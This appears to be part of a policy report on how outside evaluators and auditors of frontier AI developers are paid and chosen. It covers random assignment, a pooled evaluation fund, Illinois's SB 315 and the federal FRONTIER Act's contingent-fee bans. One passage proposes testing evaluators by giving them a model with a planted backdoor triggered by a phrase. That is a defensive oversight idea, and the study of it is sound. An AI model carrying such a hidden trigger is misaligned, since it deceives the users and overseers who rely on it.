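The version that became law in July, as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, was weaker. Under the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to study the idea for two years and then set up an assignment system for complicated securities, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate". The study had to cover how to set the agencies' fees, whether assignment would raise constitutional problems, and whether it would create moral hazard, perhaps because investors would take less care with a rating the government had arranged.

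The SEC's December 2012 report compared three approaches and recommended a roundtable (Orrick), which the SEC held in 2013. In 2021, the House Financial Services Committee noted that the SEC had done nothing since then to reform the issuer-pays system. Democrats on the committee had drafted a bill to create an assignment board, and a version of the House's *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* (2022) was still a draft the following April. Issuers typically still pay for ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*, which counts registered agencies up to March 2024.

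Opponents of assigned ratings had reasonable arguments. Randazzo, then director of economic research at the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the SEC that assigned ratings were a highly engineered solution and vulnerable to unintended consequences. He preferred more competition, including a way for outside firms to challenge a published rating. Challenging an AI evaluation would be harder, because an outside firm often can't repeat it without access that only the developer can give.

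The delay suggests that if Congress wants someone other than the developer to choose AI evaluators, it should set up the system in the law itself, with a starting date, rather than leave it to an agency's discretion.

### What a kickback rule leaves alone

Suppose three evaluators each charge a flat $1 million, a fair price, and are paid regardless of what they find. Given 100 models with ambiguous test results, the first would pass 90, the second 60 and the third 30. A developer that has read their earlier reports hires the first.

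Nobody has paid for a pass, and the evaluator may believe in its own standards. A prosecutor would have no case unless the developer had also offered something for a good result. But by choosing this evaluator, the developer has raised its chance of passing from 60 percent, the average across the three evaluators, to 90 percent. If every developer does the same, the strict evaluators will lose their clients and either relax their standards or close.

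Random assignment would bring the chance back to 60 percent. It would also make a bribe more tempting, because a developer that draws the strictest evaluator can't replace it. The developer might offer the evaluator consulting work or its lead tester a job. Duflo and colleagues think random assignment makes side payments harder to arrange, but the developer and its evaluator would still meet.

A kickback rule would therefore be more useful, and easier to write, alongside assignment than by itself. If all fees come from a fund, the developer has little legitimate reason to give its evaluator any money. The law could ban any payment or job offer from the developer during the evaluation and for a year or two afterwards, with an exception for the model access the tests need. Prosecutors wouldn't have to work out the market price of an audit or prove what the developer hoped to get in return.

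### A pooled fund for AI evaluation

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund of this kind. Each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for their financial audits.

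Under this formula, a company's contribution doesn't depend on what evaluators find or how many evaluations it gets. If six companies each paid $10 million a year, the fund would have $60 million. That would pay for 40 audits at $1 million each and full repeats of eight of them as spot checks, leaving $12 million for administration.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie also want eligibility rules and regular rotation for evaluators, and a protected way for them to report interference.

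A company that contributes $50 million to a voluntary fund could threaten to stop paying after a harsh report, and every evaluator would know it. The threat would be less direct than refusing to renew one evaluator's contract, but the fund's managers might start choosing evaluators who don't cause trouble. A levy that developers must pay by law, and that a government agency collects and passes on, would be safer. If the levy were based on spending on general-purpose AI, companies might still argue about which of their data centres count, so a charge per model or a share of revenue might be simpler.

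The proposal doesn't call for assigning evaluators by lottery. A fund that picks evaluators itself can match their skills to the job, but whoever controls the fund can favour some of them. A lottery among all evaluators would be fair but could send a specialist in biological risks to test a model's hacking ability. A sensible compromise is for the nonprofit to draw at random from a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of test, though someone would still have to decide who belongs on each list. The Brookings paper described a similar job for the body that assigned rating work, which would judge each agency's ability and accuracy and set its pay.

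### Expertise, security and cost

The shortage of expert evaluators is probably the most serious practical problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to take standard measurements. For some dangerous AI abilities, there may be only two or three evaluators whose opinion is worth having. If only one is on the list, a lottery changes nothing, though guaranteed pay from the fund would still make it easier for that evaluator to be harsh.

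Assignment could also waste time if each new evaluator has to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. An AI evaluator could have a three-year term that the developer can't end, followed by a new random assignment.

Developers will also object on security grounds. An evaluator may see an unreleased model, or learn how to make it help with a weapon, and a leak could do serious harm. A developer that has spent months building trust with one evaluator won't want to give a new one access to its systems. The fund could vet evaluators' security before listing them, and evaluators could do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted methods of analysis.

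But if each developer could reject evaluators on security grounds, it could use that power to reject strict ones. The fund should decide whether an evaluator is a security risk, perhaps with advice from a government security agency, and a developer that objects to an evaluator should have to give its reasons in writing. A single objection may be genuine, but a developer that always objects to the same critical evaluator would be hard to believe.

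Cost seems less of an obstacle. The audit fee in Gujarat rose from about 24,000 to 45,000 rupees. The researchers put the total cost of the reform at around $1,300 per plant, against benefits of perhaps $7,300 from cleaner air and water, though they call these figures far from definitive. Under the proposal, an AI company with $20 billion of capital spending would contribute $10 million. Staffing the spot checks would be harder than paying for them, because eight repeat audits would need the same scarce people as eight new ones.

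### From smoke to model safety

The Gujarat auditors measured pollutants such as chimney dust, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An engineering college could repeat the measurement soon afterwards, using the same method, to check whether the auditor's number was plausible. AI evaluation has few limits of this kind. If a second team gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen and the first team didn't, the first team may have been lenient, it may have had less time or skill, or the model may have changed.

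Some of an AI evaluator's work is nearly as easy to check as a dust reading. A second evaluator can confirm that the first ran the 500 tests in its report, rerun a sample of them on the same version of the model, and look for failures that the first left out. Much of the cheating in Gujarat was probably crude, with auditors reporting measurements they had never taken. Assignment and spot checks should work about as well against an AI evaluator that reports tests it never ran.

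They would do less to stop an evaluator from running every test and then describing an ambiguous result a little too favorably. Paying a bonus for agreement with a second evaluator could even make things worse, because both evaluators would have a reason to give the conventional answer, and one that found a new danger might lose money for reporting it.

A better test of accuracy would be to plant a known problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The fund could ask a developer to train a test version of its model with a hidden flaw, such as obeying any request that contains a certain phrase, and give it to an evaluator as part of a normal evaluation. This would measure the evaluator's skill as well as its honesty, but only for flaws that people know how to plant.

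The Gujarat results also come from only two years. The researchers warn that over a longer period, the people doing the spot checks might start colluding with the auditors. In AI this could happen sooner, since most evaluators know each other and expect to check each other's work.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them, at least against the worst plants. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off power or water at least once to about one in ten of the plants studied. Assigning evaluators would probably achieve less under the White House accord, which doesn't seem to stop a developer from releasing a model after a damning report.

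## Illinois and the FRONTIER Act: payment rules written for AI auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Developers there may choose and pay their auditors but may not make the payment depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has a payment rule with almost identical wording.

This payment ban is much narrower than the Anti-Kickback Statute. It forbids a bonus for passing, but probably not consulting work sold alongside the audit or free use of the developer's models. It covers a promised renewal only if the promise depends on the result. Only developers face penalties. This is a defensible start while there are so few auditors, but legislators could fix most of the weaknesses without putting honest auditors at risk of prison.

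### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the audit in the Illinois law, which has no equivalent in the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In California and New York, developers mostly assess their own risks and publish what they find. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes parts of the European Union's AI Act in the same way.

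The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits only of a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test leaves out a company that spends billions on training but doesn't yet sell much.

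From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A developer that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days to comply. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, whether it follows the plan, and whether it has issued the required report with each new model. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The act lists topics that the plan must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that followed a weak plan could get a clean report.

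The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment" on the audit's results.

The auditor delivers its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the state attorney general is entitled only to a redacted version. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature, so at least one person's reputation depends on it.

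Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty section covers only the violations it lists, and paying an auditor according to the results isn't one of them. But failing to have the independent audit that the act requires is listed, so the attorney general could argue that an audit with a bonus for passing isn't independent and doesn't meet the requirement. This is probably the better reading, because otherwise the payment ban would have no penalty, but a developer would contest it.

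The auditor must also report on compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the payment ban, which in effect includes whether its own fee was lawful, and an auditor that has accepted a bonus is unlikely to report it.

### The FRONTIER Act and its two kinds of evaluator

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). A week after the bill was introduced, ten members of Congress, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged House leaders to move quickly on AI legislation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan,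 Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)).

The bill is still not law. Trahan had revised it by 4 December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it as one of three serious federal proposals on frontier AI. The details here come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and some may have changed since.

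According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July version would have stopped states from imposing their own audit requirements, a provision aimed at laws like the one in Illinois. But Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three proposals now overrides stronger state laws. Illinois's emergency management agency can also prevent duplicate audits by letting developers comply through a federal law with equivalent requirements.

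The July bill provides for two kinds of outside evaluator. The first is a compliance auditor, much like the one in Illinois. A "large" developer must hire one each year if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

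Section 4(c) of the bill repeats the Illinois rules on financial interests and payment. Its penalty is clearer and potentially much larger, because it applies to any violation of section 4 and can be up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. Suppose a developer's contract promises its auditor a $100,000 bonus for a passing result and stays in force for 60 days. If a court treats this as a continuing violation, the developer could owe up to $60 million. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

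The second kind of evaluator is an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, need one. An IVO judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which is harder and more important than judging whether the developer has followed its own plan.

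The bill's ban on contingent fees covers compliance auditors but not IVOs. Under section 3(c), the Under Secretary has 180 days to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding. These must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leadership for independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would presumably ban contingent fees for IVOs too, but a later Under Secretary could weaken that rule. Congress would do better to put the ban in the law and leave the details to regulation.

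Every IVO report must include a signed certification that the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't formally withhold an unfavorable one. The bill's civil penalties apply to developers, but an IVO that breaks the rules or loses its independence can lose its licence. Because the certification goes to the government, a knowingly false one could also be a crime under the general federal law on false statements.

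### Paying for silence

Neither law requires a developer to pass an audit before releasing a model. In Illinois, a developer that gets a harsh report must publish it, with redactions, and may face a penalty for the violations it describes, but the report doesn't block a release. The Illinois auditor therefore has much less power over a developer than Kamal Patel had over the home health company, which needed Patel's signature before Medicare would pay.

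An IVO has more power under the July bill. If it decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. A corrupt developer would therefore pay the IVO not to report a risk, since it doesn't need the IVO's signature to stay in business.

A law that forbade only payments for a favourable certificate might not cover paying an evaluator to delay, soften or leave out an adverse finding. It should forbid that too.

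The MONITOR Act, a rival bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. But if officials usually followed a paid evaluator's report, the evaluator would have nearly as much power as Patel.

### Borrowed from financial auditing

The payment ban closely resembles a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted for financial auditors in 2000. Under that rule, an accountant is not independent if it provides any service or product to an audit client for a contingent fee. A fee is contingent if the client owes nothing unless the accountant reaches a particular finding, or if the amount depends on the finding. The accountant's fee can still vary with the difficulty of the work.

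The Illinois text also borrows from accounting when it tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which is accountants' name for their own detailed rules. No comparable standards exist for auditing a frontier AI developer. The FRONTIER Act's drafters replaced the phrase with a vaguer one about generally accepted approaches and methods.

Legislators copied only a small part of the system that applies to financial auditors. Three of the missing parts are especially relevant to AI:

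- The SEC rule covers contingent fees for any service to an audit client, including consulting and tax work. The AI rule mentions only the results of the audit.
- An accountant that breaks the rule is no longer independent, so the client may need a new audit and the SEC can discipline the accountant. The AI laws put the penalty on the developer.
- The SEC treats related companies on both sides as part of the auditor or the client. The Illinois act defines "affiliate", but the audit provisions don't use the word.

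European product law also restricts how certifying bodies pay their own staff. Under the 2008 template for product laws that the EU AI Act builds on, the pay of assessors and senior managers can't depend on the number of assessments carried out or their results. The Act requires outside certification only for certain high-risk systems, such as some used for facial recognition, so this isn't a system for auditing frontier models.

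The European approach addresses a gap in the American one. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm a flat $1 million, and the firm gives its lead auditor a $50,000 bonus if the developer hires the firm again. The developer has complied with the Illinois rule because none of its payments depend on the results. But the lead auditor, who signs the report, now has a personal reason to keep the developer happy. A European-style rule would at least make such a bonus hard to defend, and it would put little burden on an honest firm.

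### Compared with the Anti-Kickback Statute

The table compares the payment rules. The FRONTIER column covers compliance auditors under the July text because the rules for IVOs don't exist yet.

| Feature | Anti-Kickback Statute | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Payer and recipient | Developer | Developer |
| Proof of intent | Knowing and wilful, with the aim of inducing business | None required | None required |
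| Indirect and in-kind payments | Both covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exemptions | Twelve, including safe harbours set by regulation | None, but ordinary fees are lawful | None, but ordinary fees are lawful |
| Whistleblowers | Can sue under the False Claims Act and share the proceeds | Protection from retaliation, but no private suits | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 fine and ten years in prison, plus possible exclusion and civil damages | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

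The AI rules are stricter about intent than the Anti-Kickback Statute. If a developer's lawyer carelessly copies a success fee from another contract into an audit agreement, the developer has broken the rule even if nobody wanted a dishonest report. An investigator can often establish the violation by reading the contract. Under the statute, an investigator would have to show what the parties knew and what the payment was for.

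The AI rules, however, cover far less behaviour. Under the Anti-Kickback Statute, an offer is an offence even if the doctor refuses it. A developer that offers an auditor a bonus and is refused has probably not broken the Illinois rule, because it never made a payment conditional on anything.

An auditor could also ask five developers for a bonus, collect one, and face no penalty under either AI law. This is the clearest difference between the AI rules and a kickback law, which penalizes both sides. Because the auditor isn't liable, it can safely report a developer that offers a bribe, whereas if both were liable, both would have a reason to keep quiet. But the auditor would probably lose a client by reporting the offer, and neither law rewards reporting.

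The Illinois act's whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A bookkeeper who notices an odd payment to the auditor probably isn't one of them, but the Illinois General Assembly left the state's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. These laws protect whistleblowers from losing their jobs but don't offer them a share of the penalty.

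### A promised renewal

Suppose a developer pays $1 million for this year's audit and promises the auditor three more years of work at the same fee if the report is favourable. The Illinois rule probably forbids this, because it covers "any payment" that depends on the results, and the $3 million for future audits is a payment. The word "any" also makes it hard for the developer to argue that the ban covers only the fee for the current audit.

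A developer might say nothing, but the auditor knows that the developer dropped its last auditor after a harsh report and can guess what will happen if it writes another. The developer has still complied with the AI rules because it made no promise and set no condition. The Anti-Kickback Statute might not cover this either, since a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer meant the fee to buy a good report. But under the one-purpose test from *Greber*, a prosecutor could at least use the pattern of hiring and firing as evidence of that intent, whereas the attorney general has to find a condition under the AI rules.

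Financial regulators have a partial remedy. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements over accounting or the audit. The old auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. In Illinois, a developer that changed its AI auditor would eventually have to publish the new auditor's report, but it wouldn't have to explain the change.

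A similar announcement would be easy to require. Many developers would still prefer a lenient auditor, but investors and reporters would notice if a developer changed auditors after every bad report. Having someone else assign the auditor, as in Gujarat, would be more effective.

### Consulting sold alongside the audit

Suppose a developer's Illinois auditor sold it the $2 million of security advice in the earlier example. If the developer agreed to buy the advice on the condition that the audit goes well, the payment depends on the results and the Illinois rule probably forbids it. If the two contracts are formally separate, the attorney general would have to rely on the ban on financial interests.

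Neither law defines "financial interest". The term ordinarily means something like shares, a loan or a stake in future profits. One could argue that it also includes a large consulting contract, because an auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer benefits if the developer stays in business. But if being paid were enough, the audit fee itself would be a financial interest, and the act expressly allows that fee. A court would probably want clearer wording before holding a company liable.

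Public disclosure wouldn't reliably reveal the arrangement. The Illinois report must describe the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest and any such conflicts involving the people who worked on the audit. It doesn't have to state how much the audit firm earns from the developer. If a different team gives the advice, the audit team might have no conflict to report.

American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial computer systems, to the public companies they audit, and requires the company's audit committee to approve most of the rest. The EU AI Act bars certifying bodies from work that might conflict with their independence, particularly consultancy. The rules for IVOs could set similar limits, and the Under Secretary could use the required revenue reports to identify possible conflicts.

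A complete ban would waste some expertise, as it would with hospital accreditors. A reasonable compromise would let a firm do either job for any developer, but not both for the same developer within two or three years.

### Free model credits

Suppose the auditor receives the $200,000 in free credits from the earlier example but needs only $50,000 of them for the tests. Neither AI law forbids this if the auditor gets the credits regardless of what it finds.

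If the credits arrive only after a favourable report, the developer's lawyers would argue that credits are not a "payment". The attorney general would reply that the credits exceed what the audit needs by $150,000 and that the auditor would otherwise have had to buy them. The attorney general should win, but the Anti-Kickback Statute avoids this dispute by covering anything of value "in cash or in kind", and an AI law could use the same words.

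It should also add "directly or indirectly". Otherwise, if one of the developer's investors gave money to the auditor's parent company, the attorney general would have to prove that this was really the developer's payment to the auditor.

The reports IVOs must file might also omit free credits, since an IVO could say that credits are neither funding nor revenue. The Under Secretary could solve this by requiring IVOs to list everything they receive from developers and estimate its market price.

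Auditors in Illinois have a right to the materials they reasonably need, and the July bill adds access to systems and personnel. Access that auditors are entitled to isn't a gift, so if they are entitled to access the model for testing, they don't have to be grateful for that access.

### Why a lighter rule might be better

A rule this narrow is easy to follow. An auditor doesn't need a lawyer to tell it whether its contract contains a bonus for passing. OpenAI and Apollo Research already refuse to make pay depend on results, so the ban should disrupt very little honest work. (It will also change very little for the same reason.)

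A broad criminal ban would be much harder to work under until regulators had written its safe harbours. In health care that took about four years, from 1987 to 1991. Large accounting firms could pay for legal advice in the meantime, but a nonprofit with ten staff might switch to other work.

That would be a serious loss because there are so few good evaluators. Suppose six companies count as very large developers under the July bill. Each needs a compliance audit every year and an IVO report at least every six months, which makes at least 18 audits and reports a year, plus any extra ones the Under Secretary orders. If three organisations split this work evenly and one left, the other two would each have to produce nine a year instead of six.

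Several of the bill's provisions appear to address this problem. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses one with room for clients. IVOs could subcontract specialised tests to firms that meet the same conflict rules. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they are really independent of AI companies, and what keeps others out of the market.

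The drafters also gave IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that knowingly passed a dangerous model would therefore be immune from claims for property damage, even if the damage came to $5 billion.

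Some protection is necessary, since no small organisation could insure itself against losses on that scale. But the immunity also reduces what an evaluator loses if a false report is exposed. In the earlier invented example, the evaluator lost $10 million if a false report was exposed, and honesty was more profitable only if the chance of exposure was above 6.4 percent. If $4 million of that loss came from lawsuits that the bill blocks, the threshold would rise to about 11 percent.

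The threat of losing its licence, by contrast, gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. The Under Secretary can also order a second assessment to check the first, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. How well the threat works will depend on whether the Under Secretary is willing to close down one of the few organisations that can verify models.

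The shortage helps protect IVOs from pressure by developers. If only two IVOs have licences, a developer that dismisses one has only one alternative, which may be fully booked, so an IVO can be blunt with less risk of being replaced. Developers' power to punish a blunt IVO would grow as more IVOs entered the market, so rules on renewals may become more important as the shortage eases.

Very strict independence rules could make the shortage worse. The July bill requires applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but an IVO would presumably get most of its income from developers' fees. If the Under Secretary counted all of that income against applicants, perhaps nobody would qualify, and the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

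These are good reasons not to copy the whole Anti-Kickback Statute, but much weaker reasons to leave auditors out of the payment ban altogether. Fear of lawsuits can drive away careful auditors because even they can miss something. A rule against asking for a bonus or knowingly accepting one shouldn't drive them away, because an honest auditor can easily obey it. A civil penalty of a few times the bonus, plus a several-year ban on auditing, would probably be enough.

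Illinois's first audits aren't due until 2028, so legislators could still add auditors to the penalty section and define "payment" and "financial interest" before most developers sign audit contracts.
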